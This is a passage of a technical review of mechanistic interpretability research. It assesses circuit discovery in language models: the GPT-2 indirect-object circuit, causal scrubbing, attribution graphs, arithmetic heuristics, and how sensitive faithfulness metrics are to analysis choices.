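These problems also affect the choice of features for steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature to change what a model does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, found with a relative of the SAE, that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both features had top-activating examples about green, and both directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

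The features differed in which later features they influenced. The inactive-looking feature was connected mainly to features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the question asked for the code for green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer to the code for blue. The model therefore uses the feature, but only for some prompts, so a test on a single prompt can miss its effect.

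Anthropic then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rank the features in each group. A score of 0 meant that Opus always put the feature that steered the model first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when it saw only the top-activating examples, and 0.355 when it also saw the words that each feature directly promotes and the later features that it influences. Even with this extra information, Opus was far from reliable at picking out the feature that would change the answer, though ten groups are a small sample and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

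## Circuits found by intervention and how much behaviour they account for

Intervening on one feature can show that the feature changes the answer, but not where its information comes from or which components use it next. Circuit analysis combines many interventions to trace these steps. The best-known example in a language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and the correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

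### The indirect object circuit

A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference,

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John") = log [p("Mary") / p("John")],

which is positive when the model prefers the right name. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored higher than the other name in 99.3 per cent of sentences, but its average probability was only 49 per cent, because many other words could come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at 79.7 per cent, possibly because it requires the right name to outscore every other word.

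To find the heads that matter, Wang and colleagues used path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's contribution with its value on a sentence that had the same template and three unrelated names. Such a sentence keeps the grammar but has no repeated name. If LD falls, the head carries information that the answer depends on. They began with the heads that act directly on the output and worked backwards. In the order in which the model runs, the circuit has three steps:

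1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", where previous token heads have recorded that "John" came just before.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John". Their output steers the name mover heads away from "John".
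3. Also at the final "to", three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads compute. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They then tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the repeated name or its position. Patching in activations that pointed to a different position lowered LD at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. These heads therefore seem to pass on mainly the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself.

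Two "negative" name movers lower, rather than raise, the logit of the name they attend to, which may limit the model's loss when it is wrong. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They included eight of these backup heads in the circuit, which contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. They did not trace the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer.

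### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. F(M) is the average LD of the full model, and F(C) is the average LD when every head outside the circuit is set to its mean value over the three-name sentences.

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56.
- Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. A circuit that omits a backup route fails this test once K contains the main route.
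- Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least after the removal of some others. The smallest effect was about 1 per cent of the original LD.

The circuit looked complete when K was a random set or a whole group, such as all the name movers. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original LD. The faithfulness figure is also 87 per cent, but this is a coincidence. The damaging sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody has explained why they matter.

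A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the full circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. Judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured a circuit that left out known parts of the mechanism.

If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that does not repeat, as the circuit implies, it should make more errors when both names do. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The model then wrongly preferred "John" in 23.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent originally and 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John. The S-inhibition heads also behaved differently, attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second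 "John". An explanation of a mechanism ought to pass this kind of test, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. The model was still right about three times in four, so it must also have a way of choosing that does not depend on which name repeats.

### Causal scrubbing

Averaging out all the other components shows which ones are enough for a behaviour, but it barely tests claims about what each one computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a stricter test. Researchers write down a hypothesis about which components matter and what property of the input each represents. They then replace every activation with one from another input, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the hypothesis is right.

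Suppose the hypothesis is that one head carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to "cabinet" and that no other head matters. When the model processes "The keys to the cabinet", the test can replace that head's activation with its activation from "The dogs near the car", since both subjects are plural. It can replace the other heads' activations with those from any sentence. If the model still prefers "are", the result is consistent with the hypothesis. If the head also carries the noun's identity and the model needs it, performance will drop. A more detailed hypothesis that also specifies where the head gets its information allows further replacements in earlier layers, and the test makes all the replacements at once. Using real activations from other inputs also avoids a weakness of averaged activations, which may be values the model never produces.

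Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The hypothesis was that two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses and a third checks the nesting. Adding details about the inputs of the two counting heads gave a score of 88 per cent, adding details about the nesting head gave 84 per cent, and adding both gave 72 per cent. These percentages make the hypotheses sound more accurate than they are, because 100 per cent is the model's normal loss of 0.0003 and 0 per cent is its loss with shuffled labels. If shuffling raised the loss to 1, for example, a score of 88 per cent would mean a loss of about 0.12, or 400 times the normal loss.

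The test was more useful for revising an explanation. The standard account of induction heads is that they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35 per cent of performance. Redwood Research then revised it to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and made a few other changes, which raised the score to 86 per cent.

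A wrong hypothesis can still pass. If two properties always occur together in the data, swapping activations cannot show which one the component represents. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers.

Variengien, the second author of the indirect object paper, later applied causal scrubbing to that circuit, leaving all MLPs in place. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, called the results mediocre. He said the team had given up interpretability research because of the negative findings, and he doubted that anyone could explain models larger than toy models very faithfully. In another comment, one of the researchers said they did not know what the percentages mean, or how high a score an explanation would need to be useful.

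### Automated search

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit largely by hand. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the search by testing connections one at a time. According to a comment by one of its authors on Redwood Research's post, it is slow because models have so many connections. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients. A simple version, for a component with activation v on input x and v′ on an altered input, is

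score = (v − v′) × ∂M/∂v,

where M is the measure of the behaviour. One backward pass gives a score for every component. The estimate can be poor where the model is strongly non-linear, so researchers still have to check the resulting circuit by ablation. A search of this kind also returns a list of components without any account of what they do.

### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs can each do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit built from them may be too coarse. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace connections between learned features instead. Their method, developed at Anthropic, has five steps:

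1. Train a replacement for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It is similar to an SAE, but it predicts what the MLPs output instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. For one particular prompt, add an error term wherever the predicted output differs from the real one. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at the values they had in the original model.
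3. Compute how much each active feature s contributes to each later feature t. With the attention patterns and the model's rescaling steps fixed, this is a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection on that prompt.
4. Prune the graph by removing the features and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.
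5. Inhibit or strengthen features in the original model, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

After the second step, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error terms correct every difference. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

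The fifth step matters most, since the replacement may reach the same output by a different mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated individual features, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but much less accurate over many layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest, so those checks are coarse.

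Fixing the attention patterns leaves a large gap in the explanation. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not how the attention heads found it. A graph for the sentence about Mary and John would presumably miss most of what Wang and colleagues discovered, just as their circuit leaves out what the MLPs do. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Error terms can also hide the mechanism. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

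In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only successful cases. They say that even in those cases the findings cover a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In the graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas lie between those for Dallas and Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that such a mechanism exists, but selected cases cannot show how common it is. The tools released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let other researchers draw the graphs for some open-weight models,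 which makes it easier to test the method on prompts that its developers did not choose.

### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began, which suggests that the model looked for a rhyme before it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features and activated a feature for "green" at the line break, the model changed the final word and wrote different words leading up to it, so that the new ending made sense. The final word did not change when they intervened at other positions.

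In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. This shows that the model can write towards a word that its activations represent in advance. It is weaker evidence about how often the model does so without intervention. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they cannot tell whether the model failed to plan in the other poems or the transcoder lacked the right features.

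### Addition and the model's account of it

For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two main routes that together select 95. One uses features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate the sum at roughly 92. The other uses a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same pattern would give 92. The interventions therefore confirm that the routes are separate more clearly than they confirm the details.

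The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In one list of references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. Such cases are good evidence that the label describes a general computation, because someone looking only at sums would not have chosen them.

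When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, as taught in schools. This is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. But the graph shows no carrying step, and it includes an estimate of the total, which the model didn't mention. The researchers checked that the same kinds of features appeared when the sum was part of this conversation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that training separately shaped how it adds. If so, even a sensible explanation from a model may not describe what it did.

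### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found a similar mixture of partial rules in four open models, including Llama3-8B. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and traced the answer to MLP units in the second half of the model. About 200 units in each of 16 layers were enough for high faithfulness. One unit is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. No single unit determines the answer, but the small contributions of many units can add up to it. An automatic procedure assigned 91 per cent of the units to at least one such heuristic.

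Nikankin and colleagues then ablated all the units assigned to one heuristic. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on prompts to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. For individual prompts, ablating units from the relevant heuristics reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number from irrelevant ones. Researchers can therefore use the labels to predict which prompts an ablation will affect most, which they could not do with only a list of important units.

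The researchers were less successful at explaining the model's mistakes. They expected fewer relevant units to contribute to wrong answers than to right ones, but found slightly more on average. The units did push slightly less strongly towards the correct answer when the model was wrong. Someone who knew the heuristics would therefore struggle to predict which sums the model gets wrong.

### Circuits over units

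If MLP units work this well, circuits may not need learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared the two on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had used the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Using the hidden units inside the MLP instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better gradient method as well, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect scores, and circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Units also have no reconstruction error, because they are parts of the original model.

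Unlike Wang and colleagues, Arora and colleagues define completeness by removing the circuit and checking that the model's preference for the right verb disappears. Their 200 units pass this test and the faithfulness test, but both tests leave the attention heads running. These heads have to carry the subject's number from the word "keys" to the word "cabinet", so the units cannot be the whole mechanism.

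Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example. An automatic search found 257 units, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups as in Claude. They already knew the groups when they chose the units, which makes the resemblance less striking. Changing a group's activation altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. A test on 50 similar questions is more convincing, because changing a single unit switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. They admit that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

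### The prompts behind the percentages

The headline figures come from narrow sets of prompts, and they measure different things:

| Study | Behaviour and model | Prompts used for the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 15 sentence templates | 87% of the average logit difference |
| Redwood Research | Induction, two-layer model | Web text where induction is likely to help | 86% of the reduction in loss |
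| Nikankin and colleagues | Arithmetic, Llama3-8B | 100 correctly answered prompts for each of four operations | 96% on a scale based on the right answer's logit |
| Arora and colleagues | Verb agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | 40 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types | Nearly 100% of the average logit difference |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Next token, 18-layer model | Varied text, without the easiest tokens | Same top token in 50% of cases |

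None of these figures measures the share of answers the circuit explains. An average logit difference can look right when individual sentences are wrong. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on each of two sentences, and the circuit has 7 on one and 0 on the other, both average 3.5. Nikankin and colleagues divide the right answer's logit by the highest logit, so a right answer still scores almost 1 when its logit is slightly lower than a wrong number's. Even if a circuit scores high on faithfulness, a different circuit could do equally well, and the score can depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

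The choice of measure further narrows the behaviour being explained. Logit difference (LD) compares two names, so it does not show why GPT-2 predicts a name at all. The averages that replace the other heads' outputs preserve that prediction, because they come from sentences where a name should come next. Nikankin and colleagues likewise kept only prompts the model answered correctly, so their circuit explains only how the model succeeds.

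The figure from varied text is much lower than the others, but it comes from a harder test and concerns the whole replacement model rather than a circuit for one task. Researchers can draw an attribution graph for any prompt, but each graph describes only that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, so even the last step before the model produced the same word varied across the prompts.

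## Whether circuit findings survive changes in the analysis

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for identifying indirect objects keeps 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. To calculate this, they had to choose what to ablate, what to replace it with, where in the sentence to do so, and how to average the results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these choices but kept the same circuit.

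Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating only the connections outside the circuit raised the score substantially. Taking replacement activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average over many lowered the score, and ablating at every word instead of only at the words the circuit specifies also lowered it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0 and others above 100 per cent. The test closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates individual connections at specific words, had a median score well above 100 per cent, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

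A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 138. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores for the same circuit with the second. On a few sentences the percentage was in the tens of thousands, presumably because the model's logit difference was close to zero.

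Some of these choices change what is being tested. Replacing activations with zeros, rather than with averages over three-name sentences, also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply that too. Both tests are reasonable, but the score also rose with the number of sentences in the average, even though that number doesn't change what is being tested. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

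### Resampled prompts and other settings

A change of procedure can also lead researchers to a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect objects, verb agreement, and completing a span of years with a later year. They searched with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, and with variants such as EAP-IG, which averages the gradients over several points. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index,

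J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit).

When Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts 100 times from the same dataset, with repetition, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections have that index if they share 72 of them (72/128). The average was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Redrawing is supposed to imitate collecting new data, so it is odd that it gave a lower index than newly generated datasets did. Each redrawn set leaves out about a third of the prompts and repeats others, which may explain part of the gap.

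The instability begins before the search selects any connections, because each connection's effect varies between prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed these effects exactly in GPT-2 small and found that their standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. For gradient estimates of the effects, it often exceeded the mean. A small change in the prompts can therefore move a connection near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

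Changing the settings had larger effects. On the instruction-tuned Llama, seven configurations produced circuits whose overlap with the most typical one fell as low as 0.09 for the years task and 0.07 for the indirect-object task. The indirect-object figure is weak evidence, because those circuits had at most 12 connections and failed to match the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, and circuits that reproduce the model so poorly are unlikely to overlap much. The years task is more informative because six of its seven circuits matched the model on about 80 per cent of prompts. Two of those six, with 10 and 28 connections, had only three in common.

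Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets. They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More prompts or better estimates might fix instability, but the problem in the A-or-B network is non-identifiability, and no amount of data about normal runs would show which circuit is right.

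### Seven choices and a statement to a regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their "general logic". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who used circuit discovery for this purpose would file the same statement. The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and tested combinations of seven choices: the search method, the type of ablation, the altered sentences, the measure of faithfulness, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main experiment.

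Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine statements, which say whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that gave statement c.

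| Pairs of analyses | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Same measure of faithfulness | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, statement about layers only | 38.2% |

The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41 per cent of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28 per cent. Mahale proposes that a provider file a statement only if at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses agree on it, with a higher threshold under a stricter standard.

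Much of the 73 per cent figure is due to differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and a third of them had only 10. The program's descriptions of circuits with 10 and 10,000 connections can be expected to differ. The 27 per cent figure removes this effect but averages over two very different groups. Among circuits of equal size, the full statement flipped in 34 to 58 per cent of pairs for sizes up to 2,000 connections, and never for 5,000 or 10,000. The agreement among the largest circuits means little, because random circuits of those sizes also all agree with one another.

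Mahale devised the format of the statements, and the Act does not require them to say which layers a behaviour comes from. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not done so by August 2026.

### Different circuits with the same behaviour

Disagreement between analysts may be harmless if their circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this view with a copying task, in which the model is given "A B C D … A B C" and must predict "D". The study drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control mixture. It ran the automatic search ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

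The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that the search selected for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on verb agreement gave similar results.

The study found no difference, so the researchers had to show that their tests could have detected one. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, direct ablations had confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the study's tests detected this difference.

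Mahale answers that interchangeable circuits should succeed on the same prompts. Pairs of Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts, barely more than expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). The smallest circuits partly explain this. They were right about half the time, which is what guessing between the two names would give, so they cannot belong to a family of circuits that all do the task well. The large circuits are a better test because they were right on up to 95 per cent of prompts. Their kappa still stayed below 0.05, although circuits this accurate make few mistakes to compare.

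The two studies are compatible, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated a single search on different tokens, while Mahale also changed the search, the ablation and the measure. Differences between runs of one method may well be harmless, but after a change of method someone has to test whether the circuits are interchangeable. Even if they are, a provider could not truthfully report that the behaviour depends on the components in one circuit, since another circuit that lacks some of them would produce it equally well.

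The same study found that such tests can mislead because researchers often keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, not just those the search selected. Keeping the extra connections raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

### Networks with a known circuit

Analysts could agree and still be wrong, so researchers also test their methods on networks whose mechanism they know. *Tracr* (2023) compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. One such network computes, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head requires the position of each character, which it receives from the input through one connection.

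Miller and colleagues used this network to show that the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. Replacing the position signals with those from another text changes nothing, because they are the same for every text, but setting them to zero breaks the program. The connection is therefore unnecessary by the first test and essential by the second. An earlier evaluation counted the connection as part of the correct circuit but tested three search methods that used replacement from other texts, so all three looked flawed. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same ablation the methods used, all three found it perfectly.

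Compiled networks differ from trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) instead trains 86 small transformers to contain a known circuit. ACDC identified the circuits about as well as EAP-IG and much better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network to keep. Each network contains only one algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on a language model, but success on them is much weaker evidence that it will work.

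Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for both circuits and features, fixed many of the choices that Miller and colleagues had varied. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, plus one InterpBench network. Every prompt comes with a fixed altered version for patching. Faithfulness is

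f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)],

where m is a logit difference. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, so that the result does not depend on one threshold. They then compute two areas. The area under the curve of f rewards circuits that do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the model, so it also penalises leaving out components that make the model worse.

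Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. In a separate test of how well methods locate a chosen variable, SAE features did no better than plain units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods or filtering out components with unstable effects was particularly effective in a competition on this benchmark. Some of the instability therefore seems to be noise that better methods can reduce. Comparing methods on a benchmark can't show that the ablation it uses is the right one.

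### Higher scores for worse circuits

Researchers who have several candidate circuits usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this picks the better circuit by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. The faithfulness score, F, measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they computed a second score, Q, which was the share of the circuit's answers that matched the model's or, in the years task, the share that were valid later years. To compute F, they replaced the signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts (resampling), averages or zeros. For Q, they always used resampling. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher F had the lower Q.

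Circuits can be misranked because their components depend on signals from outside the circuit. Suppose a verb-agreement circuit contains a head that works only when it receives an outside signal, which is 1 on every sentence. Under resampling the signal is still 1, and the circuit always produces the model's verb. Zero ablation removes the signal, and the circuit's choice of verb becomes random. A rival circuit that matches the model on 80 per cent of sentences without needing the signal would then score higher, although it is worse by Q. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. Resampling can also cause it, when a signal that suits one sentence disrupts the processing of another.

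The two scores can also disagree when the model is nearly undecided. If the model gives "are" a probability of 51 per cent and a circuit gives it 49 per cent, the probabilities almost match but the answer changes. A circuit that gives it 80 per cent keeps the answer, even though its probability is further from the model's.

The table covers circuits that four automatic methods found for four tasks in pretrained models. Three of the tasks use GPT-2 small, and the fourth uses a four-layer transformer without MLPs. Each entry shows the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss in Q among those pairs, in percentage points.

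| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Ranking at random would get about half the pairs wrong. The score does much better than that under resampling, but not much better with zeros. Its mistakes under resampling also lose only one or two points, which corresponds to one or two prompts in a hundred, and some of them are probably sampling noise.

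Geng and colleagues found much larger losses when they made the candidates themselves by swapping parts of a known circuit for parts outside it. Under zero ablation, the average loss for misranked pairs was 25.5 points in both the years task and a task about acronyms. In one InterpBench network, the circuits that ranked above the known one were 61 points worse on average. Under resampling, the corresponding losses were 1.2 points for years, 4.0 for acronyms and 0.07 for the InterpBench network. The losses were therefore large only under zero ablation, and only on particular tasks. These figures also rely on resampling being the right standard, because Q depends on it. Someone who prefers zero ablation could read the same results as evidence against Q.

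To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and had a loss of at least half a point. They restored the full model's activations on some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one combination corrected the ranking on both sets. This supports context distortion as a cause, but a search this flexible might also overturn many correct rankings. Geng and colleagues also caution that the restored activations may supply information that the circuit would not compute by itself.

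### Circuits with guarantees

Two methods from 2026 guarantee stability under specified changes. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes to the prompts. Its method deletes each prompt with probability p, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a connection only if the results show that more than a fraction τ of such runs would include it.

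Suppose p is 0.95 and τ is 0.9, and someone changes nine prompts. A run leaves out all nine with probability 0.95⁹, or 0.63, so the change can affect at most 37 per cent of runs. A connection that had 90 per cent of the votes keeps at least 53 per cent, which is still a majority. In general, the guarantee covers r changes if

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

Anani and colleagues state that the circuit stays the same, but the proof shows only that each connection keeps its majority. If someone repeated the whole procedure, a connection that had fallen to 53 per cent would miss the 90 per cent threshold, so the new circuit could be smaller.

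They tested only one language model, GPT-2 small, on the years task and two versions of the indirect object task, with 100 prompts for each. The guarantees covered between 8 and 59 changed prompts. To cover 42 or more, the method had to delete 99 per cent of the prompts, leaving about one per run on average. On ordinary prompts, the certified circuits had 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections than uncertified ones and were just as accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the ablation or the search method, which had large effects in the other studies.

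Anani and colleagues also tested image classifiers, where the main guarantee covers a change to one picture out of 50. On deliberately difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the full model 7 per cent. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails does not explain the model's failure, though they present the result as an advantage. The test also gave each circuit only pictures of its own class, so a bias towards that class would raise its score.

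In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use software that can prove limits on a network's output for every input in a continuous range. They use it to find circuits whose output stays close to the full network's for any small change to an image's pixels. They can also guarantee this for any values that the excluded parts could take over such a range, so they don't have to choose between zeros and averages when ablating those parts.

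Hadad and colleagues also show why removing components one at a time can leave a circuit too large. Suppose one component computes x₂, two others each compute x₁, and the output is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output equals x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct. They prove that this cannot happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and that their guarantees have this property under certain conditions.

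Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small image networks, for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs. Circuits from the usual search, which checks only sampled inputs, passed the test for pixel changes in 10 to 47 per cent of cases. Circuits found with zeros or averages passed the test for replacement values in 33 to 63 per cent of cases. The guaranteed circuits were of similar size and always passed, but each took between three minutes and an hour and a half to find, compared with less than a second for the others. They did not test a language model, and they say verification software is still too limited for state-of-the-art networks.

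## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

A circuit that holds up under every change in the analysis may still have no practical use. Some researchers therefore test interpretability methods on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests or making a model write about a chosen topic, and compare them with simpler methods. Most of these comparisons concern SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind explain the reasoning. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. But if SAEs will eventually help with problems as hard as detecting deception, they should already do well on some easier task, or at least come close to the best existing method. The task should be one that people care about and can describe without mentioning interpretability.

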